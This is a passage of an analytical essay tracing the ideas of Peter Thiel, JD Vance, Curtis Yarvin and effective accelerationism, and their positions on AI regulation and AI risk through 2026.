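# The intellectual roots of the tech right: Thiel, Vance, effective accelerationism and American Dynamism

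## The tech right and the ideas of Peter Thiel

The tech right is a loose group of Silicon Valley investors, company founders and allied politicians who moved to the Republican side, most visibly in 2024. It has no agreed programme. The label spread during that year's presidential campaign, helped by three events in July. Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, Trump picked JD Vance, a senator and former venture capitalist, as his running mate on July 15, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced their support for Trump on July 16.

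The tech right shares Trump's coalition with the populist right, which puts workers, borders and national industry before free markets. Both dislike universities and progressive politics, but they want different things from the state. Before the 2024 election, the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan predicted that tech people, who were then to the capitalist right of the Democrats, might soon be on the internationalist left of the Republicans. By December the two camps were arguing publicly over visas for skilled foreign workers.

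They are also divided over AI, particularly AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe through misuse or because people lose control of it. Several of the tech right's best-known figures regard the fear of AI as a bigger problem than AI itself. Explaining where that attitude came from partly involves tracing the influence of ideas, and claims about such influence are hard to check.

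Claims of intellectual influence rest on three kinds of evidence: a person's own testimony that a writer or teacher changed their mind, money or employment that ties one person to another, and shared vocabulary. Shared vocabulary is the weakest, because phrases spread through podcasts and social media to people who have never read the original book, and two people who sound alike may both have borrowed from someone else. A donation or a salary proves a tie but doesn't show who influenced whom, since rich people often fund those who already agree with them. Even testimony should be treated with some caution when the speaker gains by naming a distinguished teacher.

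Peter Thiel formed his views earlier than most of the group and wrote many of them down. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and later backed political candidates including Vance. Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who in 2019 called Thiel the most influential conservative intellectual among other conservative and libertarian intellectuals.

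### The escape from politics

In April 2009 Thiel published *The Education of a Libertarian* in Cato Unbound, the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Its best-known sentence is "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Thiel explains this view mostly by recounting his disappointments. As a Stanford student in the late 1980s he started a newspaper to fight campus orthodoxy and helped to undo the university's speech codes, but concluded that he had mainly preached to people who already agreed. As a young lawyer and trader in New York he decided that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd." He argued that government guarantees had encouraged reckless borrowing before the financial crisis of 2008, and that the public response to the crisis was more borrowing and more government. He cited the depression of 1920–21 as the last one in America that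 the government had left mostly alone, and noted that a boom followed it.

He inferred from this that voters do not choose free markets, so people who want low taxes and a small state should stop expecting to get them through elections.

The argument depends on a narrow sense of "freedom" that Thiel assumes without defending. He means, above all, freedom from taxation and from direction by the state. Many people would also count a share in choosing the government as a freedom, and for them the essay describes a conflict between two freedoms, one of which Thiel prefers.

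Most of the anger in 2009 was about one sentence. Thiel wrote that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians", had turned "capitalist democracy" into a contradiction in terms. The blogger djw (2009), in *libertarians and women*, attacked both the remark and Jason Kuznicki's defence of it. Kuznicki had published the essay because he wanted a radical branch of libertarianism to face its critics in public. He pointed out that Thiel had described how women tended to vote and had not proposed to stop them.

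Thiel answered in May with *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009), also in Cato Unbound. He called the sentence a commonplace observation about the gender gap, said it would be absurd to suggest that anyone would take women's votes away, and wrote that he did not think "any class of people should be disenfranchised." He added that he had little hope that voting would make things better. The reply refutes the charge that he wanted to restrict voting rights, but it adds no support for his historical claim. Thiel does not consider the Depression or the Second World War, which are obvious rival explanations for the growth of American government after 1920.

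If elections could not deliver freedom, he thought, technology might create places beyond the reach of politics. He named three:

- **Cyberspace.** PayPal's founders had hoped to create a world currency outside government control, and Facebook let people form communities across national borders. The weakness, Thiel conceded, was that an escape into a virtual world might be imaginary.
- **Outer space.** The room is limitless, but rockets had improved only modestly since the 1960s, and he did not expect the libertarian future of science fiction before the second half of this century.
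- **Seasteading**, the settlement of the open ocean on floating platforms. He judged it less certain than the internet and far more realistic than space travel, and he funded the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman had set up in 2008.

Thiel was already hedging about the first of these a year later. In a 2010 interview, Reason's *'We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment'*, he admitted that the rules around money were formidable and hard to escape. He also gave a better argument for seasteading than the essay had. He argued that the platforms could do good even if few people lived on them, because the option of leaving improves things for those who stay. California, he said, would be worse off if its residents could not move away.

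Thiel warned against believing that technology has a will of its own and guarantees a freer future. He instead described a "deadly race between politics and technology" that was very close and still undecided. He thought one person could do little in politics, but a single inventor might decide the outcome of the race.

### Stagnation and "The Straussian Moment"

Thiel has long believed that technology is advancing slowly in this race. His stagnation thesis holds that progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. His remark about rockets in the 2009 essay is one example. Another is in an essay listed on First Things' author page, *Peter Thiel*. The essay opens with the Boeing 707 of 1958, which cruised at 977 kilometres an hour and added to the optimism of the Jet Age. Airliners today fly no faster. Thiel is often quoted as saying that we wanted flying cars and got 140 characters,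 the old length limit of a Twitter post.

He offers a cultural explanation alongside the economic one. In an interview that the Hoover Institution's *Peter Thiel On "The Straussian Moment"* (2019) summarises, he said that people turned inward and lost trust in their ability to think problems through after the summer of 1969, when Americans landed on the moon and, a few weeks later, gathered at Woodstock. The timing does not test this explanation, because a slowdown that began around 1970 fits just as well with the idea that the easiest discoveries had run out.

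Thiel thinks technological stagnation also damages politics. He told Reason in 2010 that technology is a game in which everyone can win, while government has a win-lose mentality. If he is right, politics turns bitter in a country that stops inventing, because people can then gain only at one another's expense. He still held this view in June 2026, when he told an audience in Aspen, Colorado, that the strange ways in which politics had gone mad reflected a deep technological stagnation. His own investments have not always matched this diagnosis. Reason's profile observed that they leaned towards data analysis, finance and social networks, much nearer to Twitter than to flying cars. His firm Founders Fund did, however, back the rocket company SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril.

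In his 2004 essay *The Straussian Moment*, Thiel asked what the attacks of September 11, 2001 had revealed about modern politics. The prevailing theory held that economic incentives contain violence because people who become richer have no reason to kill. But the attackers were mostly upper-middle-class Saudis, and Osama bin Laden had inherited a fortune. Thiel argued that political thought from Adam Smith to Karl Marx could not account for such men because it treats people as economic actors.

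Thiel then asked why the West had adopted so thin a view of human beings, and his answer was exhaustion. Europeans of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries had tried to settle questions of virtue and true religion by force, and the Thirty Years' War killed a large part of Germany's population without settling anything. After the peace of 1648 they agreed to stop asking these questions. John Locke turned this truce into a philosophy. He held that nobody can know what human nature is, so nobody has the authority to overrule another person's wants, and he derived freedom of religion, freedom of speech and the right to property from that ignorance. Thiel admired the result but thought it fragile, because it works only among people who have all agreed to leave the old questions alone, and bin Laden had not agreed to this.

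In the rest of the essay, Thiel looks for guidance in three twentieth-century thinkers. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defended dictatorship, held that politics is at its height when a people recognises its enemy. Leo Strauss taught that philosophers hide their real opinions from the public. René Girard, who taught at Stanford, held that people copy their desires from one another and so drift into rivalry and violence. John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, describes the essay as a kind of negotiation in which Thiel sets out two radical and violent futures under the names of Schmitt and Strauss, then offers Girard as the moderate compromise. The European Conservative also reads the essay as a case for Girard's superiority, and asks why the title refers to Strauss.

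The evidence that Girard influenced Thiel is strong because it comes from Thiel himself. He has called Girard the writer who influenced him most, says that Girard cured him of a naively individualistic libertarianism, and co-founded an institute to promote Girard's work. The effects of that influence are less clear. In Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power*, a member of Girard's reading group finds the claim that Girard's ideas led to Thiel's right-wing politics unconvincing. This doubt seems fair, since a theory of imitation and rivalry can support caution about crowds, or pacifism, at least as easily as it can support any American party.

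### From exit to endorsement

In July 2016 Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican National Convention, and he gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. This support looks like a clear reversal for someone who had called for an escape "from politics in all its forms".

In *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, Jonathan Chait (2016) argued that Thiel had already given up on democracy and was acting on his 2009 beliefs when he endorsed Trump. The documents only partly support this reading. Thiel's 2009 essay dismisses the electorate as "the unthinking demos", but in it he advises leaving politics and never calls for a strong ruler.

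Thiel's aims had changed by the end of the decade, which supports the view that he reversed his position. At the National Conservatism Conference in July 2019, he named Google, China and the American universities as opponents of the nation, and suggested tariffs of 25 percent on Chinese goods as an opening bid. According to Reason, he expressed no concern about the size or cost of government. This is the language of the populist right, and it is hard to reconcile with a wish to get away from the state. Friedman, the seasteader, explained the change to Reason in practical terms, saying that people who want actual change have to engage with existing political systems, and that a breakdown of civil order is a worse problem than government spending.

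In a passage of his 2004 essay that Upcarta reproduces, Thiel wrote that "one cannot unilaterally escape from all politics" and that those who try are deluding themselves. He was setting out Schmitt's case and may not have accepted all of it, but he had stated the main objection to seasteading five years before he recommended it. Exit from politics therefore seems to have been one of two answers he had in mind all along, rather than a settled creed that he later betrayed. By 2016 floating cities had made little progress, and Trump was promising to disrupt the institutions that Thiel blamed for decline. Thiel's method reversed and his stated goal moved from individual liberty towards national strength, but his diagnosis of a stagnant country with failing institutions stayed much the same.

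### AI, the Antichrist and the pope

Thiel entered the debate over AI risk as a donor. In the 2000s he gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on how to keep a machine smarter than people from destroying them. Thiel thought the question worth funding, though he did not necessarily share Yudkowsky's answers. By the 2019 conference speech he was treating AI as a matter of national rivalry. He called Google's work on AI in China "seemingly treasonous" and wanted the FBI and the CIA to question Google's executives.

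Thiel now gives AI a larger role. He regards it as the one promising way out of stagnation, so he sees anyone who would stop it as a threat to the future. He has also expressed his worry in religious terms since at least October 2024, when the Hoover Institution recorded a conversation with him about the Antichrist, technological risk and one-world government. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, traces what followed: four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, leaked recordings in the Washington Post in October, a repeat of the series in Rome in March 2026, and two essays with Sam Wolfe in First Things, a conservative journal of religion.

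In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist unites humanity under one rule before the end of the world. Thiel, like many AI safety researchers, starts from the premise that technology has made the end of the world a practical possibility. In the Hoover Institution conversation, he compared nuclear weapons to the fire and brimstone of the Bible. He argues that people who fear nuclear war, climate change or runaway AI will ask for protection, and that dangers that cross borders seem to call for an authority that does the same. Whoever offers "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, could then gather power that no conqueror could win by force. The Antichrist of the twenty-first century would therefore be an administrator who speaks of ethics and global coordination, rather than a mad scientist. Thiel calls campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg the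 Antichrist's "legionnaires", people who unintentionally build the machinery for a future tyrant.

Much of the portrait comes from *A Short Story of the Antichrist*, a 1900 tale by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, whose villain is a humanitarian and a man of peace. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) printed long extracts from the second First Things essay, in which Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the last days. They connect Solovyov's figure with Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through a common ethic of all religions. They also fault Benedict for hinting when he should have spoken openly. In their view, philosophers write between the lines because they expect readers in every age, but a Christian who thinks time is short has no reason to do so. This is an odd argument from Thiel, who wrote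 "The Straussian Moment", and it may help explain why he put private lectures into print.

Thiel's argument does not depend on the theology. An agency that could enforce a worldwide halt to AI would have to know what runs in every large data centre and be able to punish any country that hid one. Once it existed, it would be hard to dismantle. People would also lose the freedom to leave, which Thiel prized in 2010, because the agency would reach everywhere. Thiel sees some of this power already in place. In the lectures, according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as an "incredible machinery" that makes it hard to hide one's money. He does not claim that catastrophe is impossible. The Hoover Institution describes his position as a tension between fear of Armageddon and the danger of a one-world government.

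Critics have mostly questioned Thiel's motives. According to Fortune (2026), Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, objected that his Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Lichtenberg notes that this figure closely resembles the people who would regulate Thiel's companies. That convenient resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but Thiel's argument could still be sound. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that nobody can discuss a particular rule on its merits if those who want to regulate AI serve the Antichrist, even unwittingly.

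The main problem with Thiel's argument is that a danger can be real even if someone abuses the remedy. Governments have used wars to seize powers they never gave back, but the enemy armies were still real. Thiel objects to the remedy and gives no reason to think that advanced AI is safe. Since he grants that technology can destroy the world, he needs to compare the risk of catastrophe without controls with the risk of tyranny under them. In his lectures and essays he warns of tyranny but doesn't estimate either risk. Nor is every control a step towards world government. An outside audit of one company's model is much more limited than a global police force, and decades of tax treaties have not led to a world government.

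In his earlier writing on terrorism, Thiel thought it unavoidable to trade freedom for security, a trade he now resists for AI. He observed in 2004 that technology now let a tiny number of people inflict unprecedented damage, which is close to what people who worry about AI misuse say today. He concluded that the situation demanded more security and less freedom, and he dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of individual rights as an anachronism. The year before, he had co-founded Palantir with seed money from an offshoot of the CIA. He may have good reasons to treat AI differently, perhaps because the terrorism measures were national and an AI moratorium would be global, but he needs to make that case.

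In 2026 Thiel added a more worldly argument. In May, Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that called on world leaders to regulate AI. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026), a CNN report, describes Thiel's response on June 30 at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he was on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The panel was not recorded, but reporters could take notes. Thiel argued that the pope has listeners in the West and none in the Chinese government, so the encyclical could slow only the West in the race to build AI. He concluded that Leo was, if inadvertently, "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, told the National Catholic Reporter that this was a wartime mentality, in which anyone who is not with us works for the enemy.

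At the same event, Thiel accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of planning to rig the 2028 election for the Democrats. CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence and that Anthropic responded by pointing to a blog post on election integrity and political bias. According to the newsletter developia, he suggested only that the company could use its lead in AI to influence the vote. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he restated his charge against the pope on a podcast in September. This time he said he was not calling Leo an agent, only a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party.

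The point about China is reasonable as far as it goes. Restraint by one country may achieve little if its rival carries on, and the usual answer is an agreement that binds both. Thiel objects to American rules because China will not follow them. In his Antichrist lectures, he also objects to international rules, which China might follow, because he says they prepare the way for a world state. That leaves very little regulation of AI that he could accept. He might accept lawsuits in ordinary national courts, but at Aspen he defended a strong presidency against what he called a tyrannical government of lawyers.

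## JD Vance, Blake Masters and the disputed influence of Curtis Yarvin

Thiel's ideas entered electoral politics mainly through two men who had worked for him, JD Vance and Blake Masters. Both ran for the Senate in 2022 with his money, Vance in Ohio and Masters in Arizona. Journalists often name a second influence on them, the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wants to replace American democracy with a kind of monarchy. The evidence for Thiel's influence on the two men is much stronger than the evidence for Yarvin's.

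### Thiel's two candidates

Vance grew up in a struggling family in Ohio, served in Iraq and went to Yale Law School, where he heard Thiel speak in 2011. NonZero Newsletter traces Vance's ties to Silicon Valley to that talk, which it says was about the emptiness of elite hustle culture. In a 2020 essay for the magazine The Lamp about his conversion to Catholicism, Vance called the talk the most significant moment of his time at Yale. He recalled Thiel saying that ambitious students were competing ever harder for careers that would make them unhappy, and that technological progress had slowed. Thiel thought the two were connected, because a country that was still inventing things would have enough good careers for them. Vance recognised himself in this account of ambitious students and began to plan a life outside the law. He also wrote that Thiel, a very clever man and a Christian, contradicted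 his belief that clever people were atheists.

By 2020 Vance had a reason to be generous to Thiel, who had invested in his new fund. But Vance is specific about what Thiel argued and what he himself did next, and he describes the stagnation thesis fairly, so his testimony is still valuable evidence.

Vance later worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel had co-founded, and published his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* in 2016. By 2019, when the Hudson Institute posted an interview with him from a national conservatism conference, he was managing partner of Rise of the Rest, a fund for start-ups in the American heartland. In January 2020 he announced $93 million in funding for his own firm, Narya Capital in Cincinnati. Its backers included Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

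Vance has not always agreed with the people behind this money. Third Way, a centrist think tank, points out that he has called for breaking up Google despite his financial relationship with Schmidt. He also disagreed with Thiel about Trump in 2016. That summer, Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention, while Vance published an essay calling Trump "cultural heroin". Vance voted for Trump in 2020. In a June 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he had changed his mind because he had wrongly trusted generals and scientific experts. He said American institutions had become "sclerotic and broken" and that Trump was a weapon against them. Thiel makes much the same diagnosis, as do many Republicans who have never met him.

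Masters was closer to Thiel. As a Stanford law student in 2012, he took Thiel's course on start-ups and posted his notes online. They turned the notes into *Zero to One* (2014), a book that advises founders to look for a monopoly and avoid competition. Masters then became president of the Thiel Foundation and chief operating officer of Thiel Capital. An outsider can hardly tell his opinions from Thiel's.

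In the spring of 2021, before either man declared his candidacy, Thiel gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Vance and another $10 million to one supporting Masters. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidate. Thiel later gave more to both. Trump endorsed both men, and both won their primaries. In November 2022 Vance won Ohio by about six points, and Masters lost to Senator Mark Kelly in Arizona by about five. Thiel's money helped make both newcomers serious contenders, but it can't explain why only Vance won the general election, since Ohio was more Republican than Arizona.

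By 2024 Vance no longer depended on one patron. The Free Press noted that Thiel had stepped back from politics, at least in public, and did not donate to Trump's campaign that year. Vance attributes his place on the ticket to his early endorsement of Trump and their work together after a train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. He had also helped build a donor network. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension*, a hostile article from the right, says he and Thiel founded the secretive Rockbridge Network in 2019 and counts Andreessen among its members.

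### Yarvin's state without voters

Yarvin is a programmer who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug and founded the anti-democratic school of thought called neoreaction. First Draft (2025), a blog deeply hostile to him, explains that his best-known term, the "Cathedral", means academic and media institutions taken together. Yarvin thinks professors and journalists arrive at the same opinions because those opinions bring them status, and he doesn't claim that anyone runs the Cathedral. He also thinks permanent officials follow the lead of these professors and journalists. If he is right, voters can replace the president without changing the rest of the government.

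Yarvin sees the state as a badly managed company and would give one person, a monarch or chief executive, complete authority over it. Residents would be like customers, free to leave but without a vote. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* describes a scenario he published in early 2021, in which people overthrow a progressive elite because "their government sucked". They hand power to a celebrated business leader, since the private sector has perfected "the art of monarchy". The new ruler would first need to remove the old staff, and Yarvin's slogan for this step is RAGE, for "retire all government employees".

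Yarvin's comparison of a ruler to a chief executive leaves out most of what restrains a real one. Courts enforce contracts against a company, and dissatisfied customers can easily switch to its rivals. Yarvin's ruler would command the courts and could close the border to stop people from leaving. His theory of the Cathedral also implies that elections barely matter, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp changes in federal policy after Trump's victories in 2016 and 2024.

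### Citation, agreement and advice

The best evidence of a link between Yarvin and Vance is a podcast from September 2021. In *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?*, Prokop (2022) reports that Vance, then a Senate candidate, urged Trump to "seize the institutions of the left" if he returned to office, to replace mid-level officials with "our people", and to defy the courts if they objected. Vance introduced the subject by saying, "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin, who's written about some of these things" (quoted in IAI's *Curtis Yarvin*). He was under no pressure to credit Yarvin, and a candidate had little to gain from naming an obscure monarchist. It seems safe to conclude that Vance knew Yarvin's work and liked at least one of its proposals.

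But Vance did not need Yarvin to find that proposal. In October 2020 Trump had signed the Schedule F order to make it easier to dismiss civil servants who work on policy. Vance's advice about the courts also had an older model. He wanted Trump to say that the chief justice had made his ruling and could now enforce it, a version of a remark that legend attributes to President Andrew Jackson.

Vance and Yarvin disagree on other matters. In the 2026 interview Vance argued that workers need a say in decisions and the power to bargain collectively, and warned that leaders who think themselves better than other people cannot govern "a democratic country". In Yarvin's model of government, residents are customers and have no such say. Vance's remark about democracy proves little, because a vice president could hardly praise monarchy in public. He had less need to defend labour unions, which Republicans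 do not usually champion, so his defence of them probably reflects his real view.

These opinions have better-documented sources elsewhere. Politico's list of the thinkers and groups who shaped Vance, as summarised on Coconote, begins with Patrick Deneen, a political theorist at Notre Dame who blames liberal individualism for the decay of families and communities. Thiel is second. In the interview, Vance singled out Pope Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical defended workers' right to organise. Deneen and Leo both start from the duties people owe one another, which is very different from the idea of a state that sells services to customers.

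Yarvin denies having influenced Vance. In July 2024 he called Vance "a random normie politician I've barely even met", according to a Guardian article that Brewminate reposted. Three months later The Verge wrote that nobody online had shaped Vance's thinking more. Vance has described Yarvin as a friend, which Yarvin has also disputed. The denial deserves some weight because writers seldom play down their influence on the powerful, though Yarvin may have wanted to spare Vance embarrassment during the campaign. The two did know each other, and the headline of The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* could describe a joke between acquaintances as easily as a rebuke. Vance could have read Yarvin closely even if they had barely met, since Yarvin's work is online.

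Showing that Vance acted on Yarvin's advice would require linking a particular recommendation to a decision, but the usual argument relies on resemblance. When the new administration offered federal workers severance pay to resign in January 2025, First Draft saw Yarvin's programme at work. That month Yarvin attended an inaugural gala where, according to IAI, he was "an informal guest of honor". His reception there doesn't show that the administration took his advice, and Trump's own Schedule F order is a simpler explanation for the attack on the civil service. Yarvin soon complained that the administration was far too timid to bring about the regime change he wanted. His disappointment would make sense if the government had adopted some of his language but little of his plan.

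There is even less evidence that Yarvin influenced Masters. Prokop reports that Masters had also cited Yarvin, presumably because he found something useful in his work. But Masters lost his election, so he never held an office in which he could have acted on Yarvin's ideas.

Thiel is a different case because he was rich and well known before Yarvin had readers. IAI lists Thiel among Yarvin's followers, in the sense that he reads Yarvin's work, and Prokop's article puts Yarvin "in the ear of" Thiel and the two candidates. Max Read argues in his newsletter that such coverage often gets the direction of influence backwards. He suspects that Thiel already wanted power and that Yarvin supplied some intellectual cover for it. The dates partly support Read. Thiel wrote "The Straussian Moment", with its doubts about liberal politics, three years before Yarvin's blog began. Thiel's 2009 essay came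 two years after the blog began, so Yarvin could have hardened his view of democracy. But Thiel was then recommending escape from the state, while Yarvin wanted to capture it.

The Bulwark describes a more modest role for Yarvin, saying he gave the tech right permission but few new ideas. This fits the podcast. Plenty of conservatives had attacked the press and the universities for decades, as the extremism researcher Robert Evans told The Guardian. Yarvin made those complaints sound like a theory of government, so people who might have been embarrassed to propose a purge could present it as a serious idea.

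### Vance on AI

Vance's views on technology already looked inconsistent when he joined Trump's ticket. ChinaTalk wrote that he took it as given that China is the biggest threat to the United States. NonZero Newsletter pointed out that China could use Meta's Llama, a model anyone can download, to soften the effect of American restrictions on advanced chips. It suggested that Vance's wealthy Californian allies helped explain his puzzling mix of views on regulation. Third Way noted that his hostility to "Big Tech" matched that of Thiel and Andreessen, and said it could be either principled or self-serving.

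Vance set out the administration's AI policy in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine* (Soliman, 2025) describes a programme of American leadership and resistance to regulatory overreach. According to Chronicles, Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves. Economists call it regulatory capture when established firms shape rules to keep out competitors. Vance acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, comparing it to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon that is harmful in the wrong hands and a tool for liberty in the right ones.

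Thiel, Andreessen or an ordinary Republican who dislikes regulation could have given most of that speech, so it is poor evidence of Thiel's influence in particular. Vance's speeches in 2026 make it hard to defend the conclusion in Chronicles that he and Andreessen held identical views on AI and that Vance was merely better at hiding them.

On May 28, 2026, Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that no effect of AI worried him more than the changes it would bring to war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vance to USAFA Grads*. He insisted that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Stassis (2026), in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*, reports that he told the cadets not to "submit" to AI and to be "jealous and selfish" about their role. The Jesuit magazine America adds that Vance cited Pope Leo XIV's new encyclical, *Magnifica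 Humanitas*, and said he wanted to endorse its call for the most rigorous ethical constraints on AI in war. Thiel attacked the encyclical in Aspen a month later, treating the pope as an obstacle. Vance had treated the pope as a moral authority on AI, although he endorsed only the encyclical's teaching on warfare and did not take up its call for regulation.

The two men also disagree about economics. In the June interview Vance said he did not expect mass unemployment. He argued that outsourcing and immigration had destroyed the factory jobs that people blame on robots, and that more people were working at the end of the Industrial Revolution than at the start. He feared instead that the rich would become much richer while everyone else stagnated, as he believes happened before fascism and communism spread in Europe. Vance doubts that a government could let AI companies accumulate trillions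 and tax the money back later, so he prefers to strengthen workers' bargaining power beforehand, though he admitted that he had not worked out how. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who was not surprised by the lack of a plan because no country seems to have one. Vance's programme comes from Leo XIII and the populist right rather than from Thiel, who in 2009 wanted to escape taxation and politics altogether.

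Thiel may, however, be the source of another of Vance's worries. Vance told the interviewer that a friend, whom he did not name, had once called AI "fundamentally a communist technology", because it lets governments and corporations watch everyone. Thiel said in 2018 that cryptocurrency is libertarian and AI is communist, so he is the obvious candidate, though the phrase is now widely used.

In September 2026, Vance said on a Christian podcast that he would not be shocked if the Antichrist were walking among us, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He said he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" at some AI companies, gave the example of a burial ceremony for a retired model, and called the use of AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Thiel had been lecturing on the Antichrist for a year, but his Antichrist gains power by promising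 to restrain technology, whereas Vance was uneasy about people who treat AI as a person. Many Christians who have never heard of Thiel could share that unease.

Two weeks later Vance responded to the AI companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that companies and governments would have time to find and reduce dangers, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had backed him. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, quotes Vance telling reporters that it felt "a bit of a Trojan horse" for frontier companies to come "begging the government to regulate them". He went further on the All-In podcast. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports that he complained that people who say they have built Frankenstein want "a one-world governance structure"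 as the solution, and said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

The phrase about one-world governance is the closest Vance has come to Thiel's argument on AI, and it exaggerates the request Sunil attributes to Amodei. The advice to stop is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that stops alone leaves AI development to its competitors, as Thiel says of countries. The companies therefore want a rule that binds all of them. On the same podcast, Vance conceded that everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere and that "it's not about regulatory capture". If so, the Trojan horse may mean that an honest request for rules can still end up protecting the largest firms.

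His remaining complaint was that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers, while companies that wanted the tools to defend themselves could not get them. He repeated the concern after a White House meeting with technology leaders at the end of the month, where he also dismissed the fear of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quotes him as saying "that's just not gonna happen". He gave no argument for dismissing the AI risk that worries Amodei and Altman most. He was much less dismissive of misuse, and called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models so far.

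Days later, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), Vance likened the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to the official response to Covid. He cites the experts' record in the pandemic as one reason he lost faith in American institutions and came to support Trump, so a warning from the leading AI experts may carry less weight with him than they expect.

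He has not ruled out regulation. After the White House meeting, he said that careful rules can make people safer, but that the country should first try competition and existing product liability law. But liability pays victims after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

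## Effective accelerationism and its route into AI policy

Thiel and Vance both treat people who warn about AI as a political problem. Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement, had a more cheerful version of that attitude and wanted AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen included some of the movement's ideas in a 2023 manifesto. Less than two years later, people who shared his dislike of AI rules were running federal AI policy, though few of them had known ties to e/acc.

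### From Nick Land to Beff Jezos

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people who worry about AI. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He had since founded Extropic, a start-up designing chips for AI, so he stood to gain if AI grew quickly.

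E/acc drew more attention after ChatGPT's release, and especially after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Andreessen took an interest, as did Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Jim O'Neill, an investor who later became Trump's deputy health secretary. E/acc did not begin as a right-wing movement. The New Atlantis describes an informal Twitter poll in which its followers split about evenly between left and right.

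The word "accelerationism" came from an older and darker body of work. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as a runaway machine intelligence that uses people to build itself and will eventually discard them. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Verdon and his co-founder, who writes as bayeslord, kept Land's idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence and credited him in a footnote. They left out his enthusiasm for humanity's defeat and his later support for neoreaction, and added ideas from thermodynamics and a lot of encouragement to build things.

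### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the origin of life. Living things take in concentrated energy, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and release it as waste heat. Jezos and bayeslord claim that physics makes arrangements of matter that do this well more probable, and that evolution is a special case of the same tendency. In their account, intelligence helps organisms find energy faster. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made of many people, and say that capitalism moves resources to the ones most useful to civilisation.

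They conclude that people should help this process along by following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. This makes growth their measure of good, and they give humans no privileged place in this future. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expects intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars.

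The physics comes from Jeremy England, who published a result on self-replication in 2013 while at MIT. He considered a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature and changes from one condition, I, to another, II. One bacterium dividing into two is an example. The result is an inequality:

β⟨Q⟩ + ΔS ≥ ln [π(I→II) / π(II→I)]

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released, β is one divided by the temperature in units of energy, and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. π(I→II) is the probability that the change happens within a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability that it reverses in the same time. The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it must produce. If division is a billion times more likely than its reversal, it must produce a total entropy of at least ln(10⁹), or about 21 units.

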